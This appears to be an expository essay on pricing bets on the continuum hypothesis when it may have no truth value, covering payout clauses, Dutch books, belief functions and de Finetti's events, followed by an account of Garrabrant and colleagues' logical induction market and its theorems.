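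Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist and philosopher, defends a *multiverse* view, on which there are many universes of sets and none of them is the real one. His main evidence comes from forcing, the technique Cohen invented for his 1963 proof. Forcing adds new sets to a model of set theory, and by repeating it set theorists can make CH true, then false, then true again. Hamkins treats these models as universes where CH really does hold or fail. On this view, the answer to Cantor's question is the detailed account we already have of where CH holds and where it doesn't. Hamkins also argues that no new axiom will settle CH, because mathematicians know universes of both kinds too well to accept an axiom that implies one kind is illusory. Defenders of a single universe can reply that forcing only constructs models inside that universe, and that such models need not be alternatives to it.

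The axioms that people have proposed adding to ZFC also conflict. Gödel's axiom of constructibility implies CH, while Martin's Maximum, a strong forcing axiom, implies that CH is false.

Suppose Ann has followed this debate and is still unsure. She thinks there is a 20% chance that CH is true, a 30% chance that it is false, and a 50% chance that it has no truth value. (If the multiverse view is right, she counts CH as having none.)

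### Three clauses for the missing case

Bets that nobody wins or loses are not unusual. In "Truth" (1959), Michael Dummett contrasts a conditional bet with a bet on a conditional sentence. Suppose Bob bets that if it rains, the match will be cancelled. If this is a conditional bet and it stays dry, the bet is off. If Bob has instead bet on the sentence "either it stays dry or the match is cancelled", he wins when it stays dry.

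A bet on the continuum hypothesis (CH) could include a clause for the case where CH has no truth value. Under a *refund clause*, the buyer gets the price back. Under a *no-payout clause*, the buyer loses the price, and under a *50-cent clause*, the share pays half a dollar.

Under the no-payout clause, a share in CH has a 20% chance of paying $1 and otherwise pays nothing, so it is worth 20 cents to Ann. A share in not-CH pays only if CH is false, so it is worth 30 cents to her.

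Under the refund clause, the fair price q is the one at which Ann expects neither to gain nor to lose. If she buys a share in CH, she gains 1 − q if CH is true, loses q if it is false, and breaks even otherwise. Her expected gain is therefore

0.2(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.2 − 0.5q,

which is zero when q is 40 cents. For not-CH the expected gain is 0.3(1 − q) − 0.2q, which is zero at 60 cents.

Under the 50-cent clause, a share in CH is worth 0.2 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.50 = 45 cents, and a share in not-CH is worth 0.3 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.50 = 55 cents.

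| If CH has no truth value | Price of CH | Price of not-CH | Sum | What Bob can infer about Ann's probability that CH has no truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share pays nothing | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 | It is 50% |
| The buyer gets the price back | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 | It is below 100% |
| The share pays 50 cents | $0.45 | $0.55 | $1.00 | It is at most 90% |

Ann's doubt that CH has a truth value shows in her prices only under the no-payout clause. With refunds, 40 and 60 cents would also be right for someone who was sure that CH had a truth value and thought it 40% likely to be true. With the 50-cent clause, Ann's prices could come from someone who gave CH a 45% chance of being true, a 55% chance of being false and a 0% chance of having no truth value, or from someone who put those chances at 0%, 10% and 90%.

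If Ann became certain that CH had no truth value, both shares would be worthless to her under the no-payout clause and worth 50 cents each under the 50-cent clause. Under the refund clause, she would be indifferent to the price, because she would expect to get back whatever she paid.

### Which prices are safe from a Dutch book

A Dutch book must lose Ann money whatever happens, so adding a third possible outcome changes which prices a Dutch book can exploit. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, gives a general criterion that builds on Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*. If the contract assigns a payout between $0 and $1 to every truth status a sentence could have, a set of prices is safe from a Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible payouts.

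We can plot the payout on CH along one axis and the payout on not-CH along the other. Classical payoffs allow two points, (1, 0) if CH is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The safe prices are the weighted averages of these points, which form the line between them, where the two prices add up to $1. The no-payout clause adds the point (0, 0), so the safe prices now fill a triangle that contains every pair of nonnegative prices adding up to $1 or less. The 50-cent clause instead adds the point (½, ½), which is already on the line, so the two prices still have to add up to $1.

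If Ann's prices are a weighted average of the payout points, we can treat the weights as probabilities. Each bet at those prices then has an expected gain of zero, so no combination of bets can lose in every case. If her prices are not a weighted average, we can draw a straight line between her prices and all the payout points. Bob can use the line's slope to work out how many shares of each kind to buy or sell for a guaranteed profit.

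Prices of 40 cents for both CH and not-CH are therefore safe under the no-payout clause, though not under classical payoffs.

### Paying only on truth in every completion

We need to state the no-payout clause more fully to price compound sentences such as "CH or not-CH". Philosophers of vagueness often say that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language precise. Similarly, a share in a sentence of set theory can pay $1 if every admissible completion contains the sentence, and nothing otherwise. A share in CH then pays nothing if some admissible completions contain CH and others contain its negation, but a share in "CH or not-CH" always pays $1 because every completion contains one or the other.

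Which shares pay depends on which completions are admissible. If every completion of ZFC is admissible, a share pays exactly when its sentence can be proved from ZFC, because a sentence that is true in every completion is a theorem. The bettors could instead admit only completions that are right about the natural numbers. Shares in every true sentence of arithmetic would then pay, including shares in the sentence that ZFC is consistent (assuming that ZFC proves nothing false about numbers).

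In 1989, Jean-Yves Jaffray studied bets that may end with only partial information. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni explain in *Coherence in the aggregate* (2015) that the two sides learn some consistent piece of information at the end of the game. A share pays $1 if its sentence follows from that information and nothing if it doesn't. Jaffray proved that prices are coherent, meaning they avoid a sure loss, exactly when they form a *belief function*, a generalisation of probability that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed.

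An ordinary probability function divides a total weight of 1 among single possibilities. A belief function can also put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Ann puts 0.2 on the set {CH is true}, 0.3 on {CH is false}, and 0.5 on the set that contains both possibilities. She prices a sentence at the total weight on sets whose members all make it true. Her prices are therefore 20 cents for CH, 30 cents for not-CH, and $1 for "CH or not-CH", which is true in every member of all three sets.

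Belief functions don't have to be additive. For two sentences A and B, the price of "A or B" must be *at least* the price of A plus the price of B minus the price of "A and B", whereas ordinary probability requires the two to be equal. Here the difference is 50 cents, the weight Ann leaves undivided.

The extreme case is to price CH and not-CH at $0 each and "CH or not-CH" at $1. These prices are right for someone who is certain that CH has no truth value. They are also safe for anyone who thinks that possible, because if CH has no truth value, the three shares pay $0, $0 and $1. Every bet then breaks even, so Bob has no strategy that wins in all cases.

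With classical payoffs, the same prices lead to a sure loss. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a general strategy of buying the parts and selling the whole when "A or B" costs more than two incompatible sentences A and B together. Bob takes the shares in CH and not-CH for nothing and sells Ann a share in "CH or not-CH" for $1. One of his two shares pays him $1, which covers the $1 he owes Ann, so he keeps the dollar she paid him.

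In an ordinary market, buying a share in CH for 70 cents is equivalent to selling a share in not-CH for 30 cents. The no-payout clause also removes this equivalence, because someone who sells not-CH keeps the 30 cents if CH is true or has no truth value, and loses 70 cents only if CH is false. Ann would sell not-CH at that price, although she would pay no more than 20 cents for CH. Williams also considers a contract that pays a full dollar if the sentence has the middle status, which suits logics where some sentences are both true and false. Under that contract, Ann would pay 70 cents for CH and 80 cents for not-CH.

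### Refunds and conditional probability

The refund clause falls outside Williams's criterion because the buyer gets the price back, so the payout depends on the price. The relevant theory comes from Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who, along with Ramsey, founded the betting account of probability. In the 1930s he proposed treating "E given H" as an event with three values. It is true if E and H both hold, false if H holds and E doesn't, and void if H fails. If the event is void, a bet on it is called off. The fair price for this *called-off bet* is the conditional probability of E given H.

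In Ann's case, H is "CH has a truth value", which she thinks is 50% likely. Her price for CH is 0.2/0.5 = 40 cents, and her price for not-CH is 0.3/0.5 = 60 cents.

If Ann also trades in other contracts, Bob can force her to respect this ratio. Suppose she charges 20 cents for a no-payout share in CH and 50 cents for a share in "CH has a truth value", but will pay 50 cents for a refundable share in CH. Bob then makes three trades, and the table gives his profit in cents.

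| Bob's trade | CH is true | CH is false | CH has no truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells Ann a refundable share in CH for 50 cents | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Buys a no-payout share in CH for 20 cents | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sells Ann half a share in "CH has a truth value" for 25 cents | −25 | −25 | +25 |
| Total | +5 | +5 | +5 |

If all shares are refundable, Ann is harder to exploit. If she prices CH and not-CH at 40 cents each, Bob can buy both for 80 cents and make 20 cents if CH has a truth value. If it has none, he gets his 80 cents back. Ann can't gain, but she might break even, so this isn't quite a Dutch book.

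Refundable shares in different sentences can be void in different circumstances, and then their prices need not add up in the usual way. Suppose Ann is 90% sure of Goldbach's conjecture (G) and treats it as probabilistically independent of CH. The sentence "CH and G" is true with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. It is false if G is false, or if G is true and CH is false, which comes to 10% + 27% = 37%. The bet is void in the remaining 45% of cases, so the fair price is 0.18/0.55, or about 33 cents. The same calculation for "CH and not-G" gives 0.02/0.95, or about 2 cents. Shares in these two sentences cost about 35 cents together, while a share in CH costs 40 cents, even though CH is true exactly when one of the two sentences is.

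Bob can't turn this into a guaranteed profit. If CH has no truth value and G is false, the share in "CH and G" loses, while the share in CH is refunded. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by Ann's own probabilities, so no combination of them loses in every case.

### Degrees of truth

Under the 50-cent clause, a sentence in the gap is in effect half true, and the fair price of a share is the sentence's expected degree of truth. In Daniele Mundici's betting game, which Flaminio and colleagues also describe, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and a share pays in proportion to that degree. Mundici proved that prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they obey the version of the probability laws that applies to a logic with degrees of truth.

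The price of a bet on a compound sentence depends on how the logic treats "and" and "or". In the tables that Williams uses, due to Stephen Kleene, "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two, and "A and B" is as true as the less true. If CH is half true, so is "CH or not-CH", and a share in it is worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.50 = 75 cents to Ann. But "CH and not-CH" is also half true, so she should pay 25 cents for a contradiction. These prices are consistent with her prices for CH and not-CH, since 75 + 25 equals 45 + 55. Mundici's logic, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, has a second kind of "or" that adds the two degrees of truth, up to a maximum of 1. With that "or", a share in "CH or not-CH" always pays $1.

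Paying 50 cents is also harder to justify when a question has more than two answers. Suppose the bettors offer shares in three sentences: the set of real numbers has the smallest uncountable size (CH), it has the next size up, and it has some other size. If ZFC is consistent, it is compatible with each of them. If none of the three has a truth value, one share in each pays $1.50 in total, although no two can be true together. The bettors could avoid this by agreeing on payouts that add up to $1, such as a third of a dollar each, but nothing in set theory favours one division over another.

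Peter Milne's *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions* applies Dutch book arguments to logics with degrees of truth. Milne combines these degrees with refunds. Williams explains that in Milne's treatment of a conditional bet, the less true the condition is, the more of the bet is called off. If the condition is half true, the bettor gets half the stake back and plays for half the prize.

### Should "CH or not-CH" always cost a dollar?

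The no-payout clause leads to different prices if a share in "A or B" pays only when a share in A or a share in B does. Weatherson defends this rule in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), where a bet pays when somebody comes to *know* the sentence.

The example is a pair of bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. Even if a winning share pays $1 plus interest from the day of purchase, so that delay costs nothing, it may make sense to offer less than 50 cents for each side, because we may never find out. Gilbert Harman had observed in 1983 that the usual Dutch book argument begs the question in such cases, because it assumes that one of the two shares must pay.

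Weatherson's prices follow intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not a general law. Prices are coherent if any collection of shares guaranteed to pay at least as much as another also costs at least as much. For example, a share in "A" plus a share in "B" always pays the same as a share in "A or B" plus a share in "A and B": nothing if people know neither A nor B, $1 if they know exactly one, and $2 if they know both. The two pairs must therefore cost the same, which gives the additive law that belief functions lack. Weatherson shows that prices are coherent in this sense exactly when they obey the probability laws with intuitionistic logic in place of classical logic.

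Suppose CH will become known if CH is true, and not-CH will become known if CH is false. Ann then prices CH at 20 cents and not-CH at 30 cents, as before, but she prices "CH or not-CH" at 50 cents instead of $1.

Bettors who have agreed to accept proofs from ZFC can't use this rule, because ZFC proves "CH or not-CH". They would need a different theory. The logician Solomon Feferman, who thought CH was not a definite problem, proposed one that uses classical logic for statements about the members of a given set and intuitionistic logic for statements about all sets. He conjectured that it would not prove "CH or not-CH", and Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in 2016. The price of the disjunction therefore depends on whether someone who doubts that CH has a truth value also doubts ZFC's logic.

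Ann might also be unsure about the logic. Williams points out that such a person can break the rules of every logic they take seriously. If a sentence is certain under one logic and absurd under another, someone who gives each logic a 50% chance should price the sentence at 50 cents, which breaks the rules of both. Williams suggests averaging over all the possibilities the person regards as open. The prices must then obey the classical laws only *conditional* on the classical possibilities. Ann's prices meet this requirement, since her 20 and 30 cents become 40 and 60 when we set aside the cases where CH has no truth value.

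### De Finetti's demand that an event be checkable

De Finetti would have objected to many of these bets. He took an event to be something for which the conditions for counting as "verified" or "disproved" have been "fixed in advance". *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) turns this remark into a formal condition.

They represent what the bettors know as a state in which some sentences are true, some are false, and the rest are undecided. From each state the bettors can reach certain later ones by learning more. A sentence already decided in the current state is a *fact*. An undecided sentence is an *event* if, whichever way the truth turns out, the bettors can reach a state that reveals it. It is *inaccessible* if they can't reach any state that decides it.

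For example, "it will rain in Russell Square tomorrow" is an event. The claim that a specific number of raindrops fell there last winter is inaccessible, because nobody counted them or can count them now. A standard probability function might assign 50% to each of these sentences. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the only coherent price for an inaccessible sentence is zero. Anyone who pays more loses money, because the share will never pay out. The negation is also inaccessible, so its price is zero too, but the disjunction of the two is a logical truth and costs $1.

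If nobody will ever be able to decide CH, the prices are again $0, $0 and $1, but here they don't depend on whether CH has a truth value. The number of raindrops was a definite fact, and de Finetti's condition still rules out betting on it. Someone who believed in a single universe of sets, but thought we would never learn whether CH holds there, would have to price CH as Hamkins does.

Combining two events doesn't always produce another event. In *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni consider an experimenter who can measure either an electron's position or its energy, but not both. Each can be bet on separately. The claim that the electron has both a particular position and a particular energy can turn out false if the one measurement contradicts it, but it can never turn out true, so a share in it is worth nothing.

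Their treatment of the sentence "this program halts on this input" is less convincing. They argue that since no algorithm solves the halting problem, the bettors can never know that the program runs forever. The sentence would then be neither an event nor inaccessible, and their theory would give it no price. But the halting problem is unsolvable only in that no single algorithm answers every case. We can easily prove that many particular programs never halt, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. The sentence can be settled for those programs, and for others the bettors may not know whether it can be. Applying de Finetti's condition requires knowing what can be found out, and for an independent sentence that may be as hard to determine as the answer itself.

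### Does the clause change the subject?

One could object that none of these contracts is a bet on CH. Ann's beliefs stay the same, yet she pays 20, 40 or 45 cents for a share depending on how it settles if CH has no truth value. At most one of these prices can be her degree of belief in CH, and perhaps none is. On this view, the clause for that case turns the contract into a bet on some other proposition, such as "CH has a truth value and is true".

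One reply is that all bets are like this. As Harman noted, someone who bets on a sentence generally cares about whether people will *discover* that it is true. The bet on rain in Oslo was really about what the rain gauge would show. This reply defends betting but gives up the claim that prices measure belief in the sentence itself. Harman used the point to argue against basing the logic of ordinary statements on probabilities, since bets would lead to intuitionistic logic even for people who accept classical logic. The difference between being true and being discovered to be true hardly matters for rain, because the gauge is nearly always right, but for CH it accounts for half of Ann's probability.

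A better reply is that some payout clauses fit the sentence and others don't. Williams asks how strongly someone who knew everything would believe a sentence with no truth value. If that person would reject it completely, a share in it should pay nothing, and if they would be half-confident, it should pay 50 cents. A payout that doesn't match this belief creates conflicting demands. Suppose the all-knowing person would be half-confident in CH but the share pays nothing. Someone certain that CH has no truth value should then believe it to degree ½ to be accurate, but value the share at zero to avoid losing money. Williams leaves open whether the correct belief determines the correct payout, the payout determines the belief, or neither determines the other.

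If the correct belief comes first, we can test degrees of belief without bets, by measuring how far they are from the ideal ones. Suppose Ann believes both CH and not-CH to degree 0.4. If CH is true, the ideal degrees are 1 and 0, and the sum of her squared errors is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If she believed both to degree 0.5, the sum would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The sums are the same if CH is false, so if these are the only two cases, she would do better to switch to 0.5 whether or not CH is true. But if CH may have no truth value, and the ideal degrees are then 0 and 0, her sum in that case is 0.32, against 0.50 if she switched. Switching is then no longer better in every case, so this test doesn't rule out believing both to degree 0.4. The Dutch book argument with the no-payout clause doesn't rule it out either.

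The reply works only if we know what the ideal belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Hartry Field proposed in 2000 that someone who regards a sentence as indeterminate should have a low degree of belief both in it and in its negation. The amount by which the two degrees add up to less than 1 measures how indeterminate they take the sentence to be. This fits Ann's prices of 20 and 30 cents. Tim Maudlin, who uses the same three-valued tables for paradoxical sentences, denies that the middle status gives any guidance about what to believe. Field later rejected the idea that every sentence has a definite status, even a non-classical one. If he is right, there may be no fact about which of the contract's clauses applies.

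Dummett's essay gives a reason to doubt that the third outcome of a bet, in which it is called off, corresponds to anything in the sentence. A mother who tells her child "if you go out, wear your coat" has forbidden the child to go out without one, and a child who stays at home has obeyed her. Similarly, Dummett argued, someone who makes a statement rules out certain situations. If one of them obtains, the statement is wrong, and otherwise it is right. The two sides can call off a conditional bet because they have agreed to return the money, but a speaker makes no such agreement.

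The view that CH has no truth value also faces a logical difficulty. People normally accept that CH is true if and only if the set of real numbers has the smallest uncountable size, and that not-CH is true if and only if it doesn't. So if CH is not true, the set doesn't have that size, which makes not-CH true and CH false. Anyone who thinks CH has no truth value has to reject a step in this argument. They usually interpret "true" in the contract as "true in every admissible completion", so that CH can fail to be true without its negation being true.

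The objection is hardest to answer on the question of which completions are admissible. If the contract admits every completion of ZFC, Gödel's and Cohen's results already show that CH falls into the gap, provided ZFC is consistent. The two sides could settle the bet today, and Ann's 20% and 30% would drop to zero. If the contract admits only completions that correctly describe the one real universe of sets, the bettors are assuming that such a universe exists, and then CH has a truth value. Ann's 50% reflects her uncertainty about which of these descriptions is appropriate. A contract that leaves this open needs a referee who can resolve the dispute between Hamkins and the defenders of a single universe.

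The refund and 50-cent clauses need this referee, because someone has to declare that CH has no truth value before the seller pays. The bettors could replace the declaration with a deadline, but then the buyer would get a refund whenever nobody had settled CH in time, even if CH had a truth value. Under the no-payout clause, the seller owes nothing whether CH has no truth value or nobody has established one yet, so the two sides never have to decide which is the case.

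## How can a share that never pays out still have a value?

Under the no-payout clause, a share in an independent sentence may never pay its owner anything. The share can still be worth money because its owner may be able to sell it for more than they paid, or hold it with other shares so that the whole collection is worth at least a known amount. *Logical induction*, the market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed in 2016, relies on both sources of value.

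The ordinary Dutch book argument sets too strict a standard for people who are still working out what their axioms imply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, notes that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Logical induction instead requires that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

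### How the market works

Each day a program lists a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. An imaginary market maker has to buy and sell any number of shares at these prices, including fractions of a share. A trader can also sell shares without owning any, which means promising to pay $1 per share if the sentence is true.

A *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters. A *plausible world* is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem listed so far. Many worlds that are plausible on the first day contradict theorems not yet listed, and they stop being plausible once those theorems appear. If a sentence is independent of PA, then on every day some plausible worlds make it true and others make it false.

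A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell each day. It must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its output is a rule that turns prices into orders. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes the orders only slightly.

One simple trader compares the prices of A and not-not-A, which are true in the same worlds. It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, in proportion to the price gap. If A costs 40 cents and not-not-A costs 45, it buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of not-not-A. The two positions cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps a quarter of a cent without needing to know what A means.

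To find a trader's net worth in each plausible world, we add its cash to the value of its shares there, counting a share as $1 if its sentence is true in that world and as nothing otherwise. Suppose a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. Together, these orders cost it $2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list of theorems, its four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and it owes nothing on the three it sold. Its net worth is $1.53 in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents in worlds where it is true.

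### What it means to exploit the market

Let T₁, T₂, … be a trader's trades on successive days, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be its net worth after day n according to world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is some limit on the trader's losses that no plausible world ever exceeds. But for any sum of money, however large, there is a day on which some plausible world puts the trader's net worth above it.

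For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the trader is $5 up in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

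A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

### Gaining from shares that never pay

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a trader gains without ever owning a share that pays. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ alone. For instance, φ could be Con(PA), and ψ could be "Goodstein's theorem is false". PA proves that Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA), so it proves "φ or ψ".

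A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

| World | Value of the 20 shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ are both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Only φ is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither is true | $0 | −$5 |

When "φ or ψ" appears on the list of theorems, the worlds in the last row stop being plausible. The shares are then worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever appear on the list.

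A single purchase like this doesn't exploit the market, because the gain is at most $15. But if the prices stay at 20 and 30 cents after the theorem appears, the trader can buy the same shares again every day and gain at least $5 each time. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the prices that low.

### Why prices settle down

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, even if the theory never proves or refutes the sentence. The argument depends on traders being able to resell their shares.

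Suppose the price of a share in the continuum hypothesis (CH) never settled, falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it when the price next went above 60. Each round would earn at least 20 cents. Because the trader would hold at most one share, it would never be more than 40 cents down in any world, while its cash would grow without limit. It would therefore exploit the market even if nobody ever found out whether CH is true, or whether it has a truth value at all.

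The limit of one share matters because it caps the trader's possible losses. A trader that bought 10 shares at a low price and sold them at a higher one, then did the same with 100 and then 1,000, would also profit each round. But while it held the 1,000 shares, it would be deep in debt in worlds where CH is false, and the possible debt would grow with each round. Because its possible losses would have no limit, it would not count as exploiting the market.

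The trader in the actual proof has to be continuous, so it buys and sells gradually as the price crosses a narrow band. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability and so describe a probability distribution over the completions of the theory.

### Why the price of an independent sentence can't tend to zero

Suppose PA doesn't refute φ, but the price of φ tends to zero. A trader starts with $1. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when the price falls below 25, a third when it falls below 12.5, and so on. The table shows the trader's net worth if it pays these maximum prices.

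| Shares bought | Total spent | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | −$0.75 | +$1.25 |
| 3 | $0.875 | −$0.875 | +$2.125 |
| 10 | just under $1 | just over −$1 | just over +$9 |

The trader never spends more than $1 in total, so it can't lose more than that. If the price of φ tends to zero, the trader eventually buys as many shares as we like. Since PA doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world where φ is true and each share is worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price of φ can't tend to zero in a logical inductor.

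By the same argument, with selling in place of buying, the price can't tend to $1 unless PA proves φ. The trader sells one share when the price rises above 50 cents, another above 75 cents, another above 87.5 cents, and so on. If φ is true, it loses at most 50 cents on the first, 25 on the second and 12.5 on the third. If φ is false, it keeps everything it received.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*. It concerns only prices in the limit. If somebody set every price to zero on day 23 and restored the old prices on day 24, the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days can't create or remove an unlimited gain.

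Non-dogmatism also implies that no program can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin and a later day on which the price was outside that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, we would find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so we would find such a day for a small enough margin. We could therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which Church showed to be impossible.

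A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* concluded that nobody can, even in principle, run the process long enough to trust that its probabilities are reasonably accurate. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what to pay for a share today, because the theorems describe the long run and the bettor can't tell when the long run has begun.

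### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes the inductor's prices.

"Logical Induction" first lists all the polynomial-time traders. Nobody can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the paper pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program if it runs for more steps than the polynomial allows. The resulting list contains every polynomial-time trader at least once.

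Next, each trader gets a budget. Before each trade, the algorithm works out how much the trader has left in each plausible world and how much the trade could lose there. If necessary, it scales the trade down so that the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world. If a trader has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world, it can't trade any more. A trader whose losses always stay below the budget trades exactly as it would have without one.

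The third step merges all these traders into one. Nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader will need, so the merged trader includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It carries out a fraction 2^−(k+b) of the trades of trader number k with budget b. These fractions shrink so fast that all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does one of its copies, and the merged trader, which receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, exploits it too. Protecting the market against the merged trader therefore protects it against every trader on the list.

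The last step is to choose prices at which the merged trader can't gain. Suppose it trades in only one sentence and orders 0.6 − p shares when the price is p dollars, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The algorithm searches for a price that stays the same when we add the number of shares ordered to it. Here that price is 60 cents, where the order is zero. If the trader were still buying at $1, we would cap the price there, and the trader would pay $1 for a share that can't be worth more. If it were still selling at $0, it would receive nothing for the shares it sold.

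With many sentences, the order for each one can depend on the prices of all the others. We can treat a list of prices as a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Adding the orders to the prices, with the caps at $0 and $1, maps each point of the cube to a point in the same cube. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point, for each sentence, the merged trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't gain in any world.

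The algorithm searches for a close enough approximation by trying one list of fractions after another. It accepts prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of less than $1. The search is far too slow for practical use.

Setting prices against a known trader is not difficult. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, does it for an ordinary asset by moving the price against whatever position a given program takes. If the program holds one share, the price falls from 100 to 90 and the program loses 10. If it then bets on a fall, the price rises to 99 and it loses 9. If it then does nothing, the price rises to 108.9. But this defeats only the chosen program, because a trader who always holds the asset and one who always bets against it can't both lose on the same price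 move. A logical inductor can deal with all its traders at once because it lets each of them make a limited gain.

Svozil also proves that if the price changes at every step, a trader who has the program that generates the prices can profit every time. A logical inductor's protection is similarly limited, because it covers only polynomial-time traders. Someone with enough computing power to calculate the far digits of π could still profit from shares priced at 10 cents.

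### A sentence about its own price

The construction depends on traders being continuous, and a sentence that refers to its own price shows why. By the coding that Gödel used, we can write a sentence χ that is equivalent to

"the price of χ on day 100 is below 50 cents".

If the price that day is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who could respond to the exact price would buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. The algorithm could then find no suitable price, because the buy order would push any price below 50 cents up to $1 and the sell order would push any other price down to $0.

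A continuous trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51, but as the price rises between them, its order has to pass through every size in between, including zero. The algorithm can choose the price where the order is zero. In effect, the trader can see the price only to a limited precision, so it can't tell whether a price very close to 50 cents is above or below it.

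Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we write a sentence for each day saying that its own price that day is below 50 cents, the price tends to 50 cents as the days go by. If the sentences say "below 80 cents" instead, the price tends to 80 cents. Anyone can settle such a sentence afterwards by calculating the price precisely, so these shares do pay out.

The sentence E, on which the computable payoff rules for Σ2 sentences failed, is harder to settle. If we construct it for a logical inductor, it means "from some day on, the price of E is never above 50 cents". The price of E has a limit, by the convergence theorem. If the limit is above 50 cents, E is false, and if it is below 50 cents, E is true. Resale therefore makes the price of E converge, but only to the wrong side of 50 cents or to exactly 50 cents.

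### Which theory, and what about quantifiers?

Logical induction is still a standard reference for this problem ten years later. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), presents it as one way for an agent to put a probability on what an unfamiliar program will do before the agent has a proof. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see important limitations in it.

One objection to valuing shares by plausible worlds is that the method makes no use of the quantifiers "some" and "every", and so doesn't relate the price of "7 has property P" to the price of "some number has property P". This is true of the plausible worlds themselves, which only have to follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In these worlds, a sentence that begins with a quantifier is a single unit with its own truth value, so "7 has property P" can be true while "some number has property P" is false.

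A footnote by Garrabrant and colleagues gives part of the answer. The deductive process has to list the axioms of first-order logic among its theorems, including "if 7 has property P, then some number has property P". Once it lists this axiom, worlds that violate it are no longer plausible. If "7 has property P" still costs 60 cents and "some number has property P" costs 50, a trader can sell the first and buy the second. The trader keeps 10 cents and can't lose on the shares in any remaining world. In the limit, the general sentence must therefore cost at least as much as each of its instances.

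The price of a general sentence still doesn't follow from the prices of its instances. PA proves every case of Goodstein's theorem, and the cases are easy to write down even when their proofs are enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for such a sequence of cases, the price a logical inductor gives the case for n on day n tends to $1 as n grows, possibly long before the proof of that case appears. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced cases, waiting for each one to be proved before buying the next. Yet the price of Goodstein's theorem stays below $1 forever, because PA doesn't prove it. There are always plausible worlds where every case we can name is true and the theorem is false.

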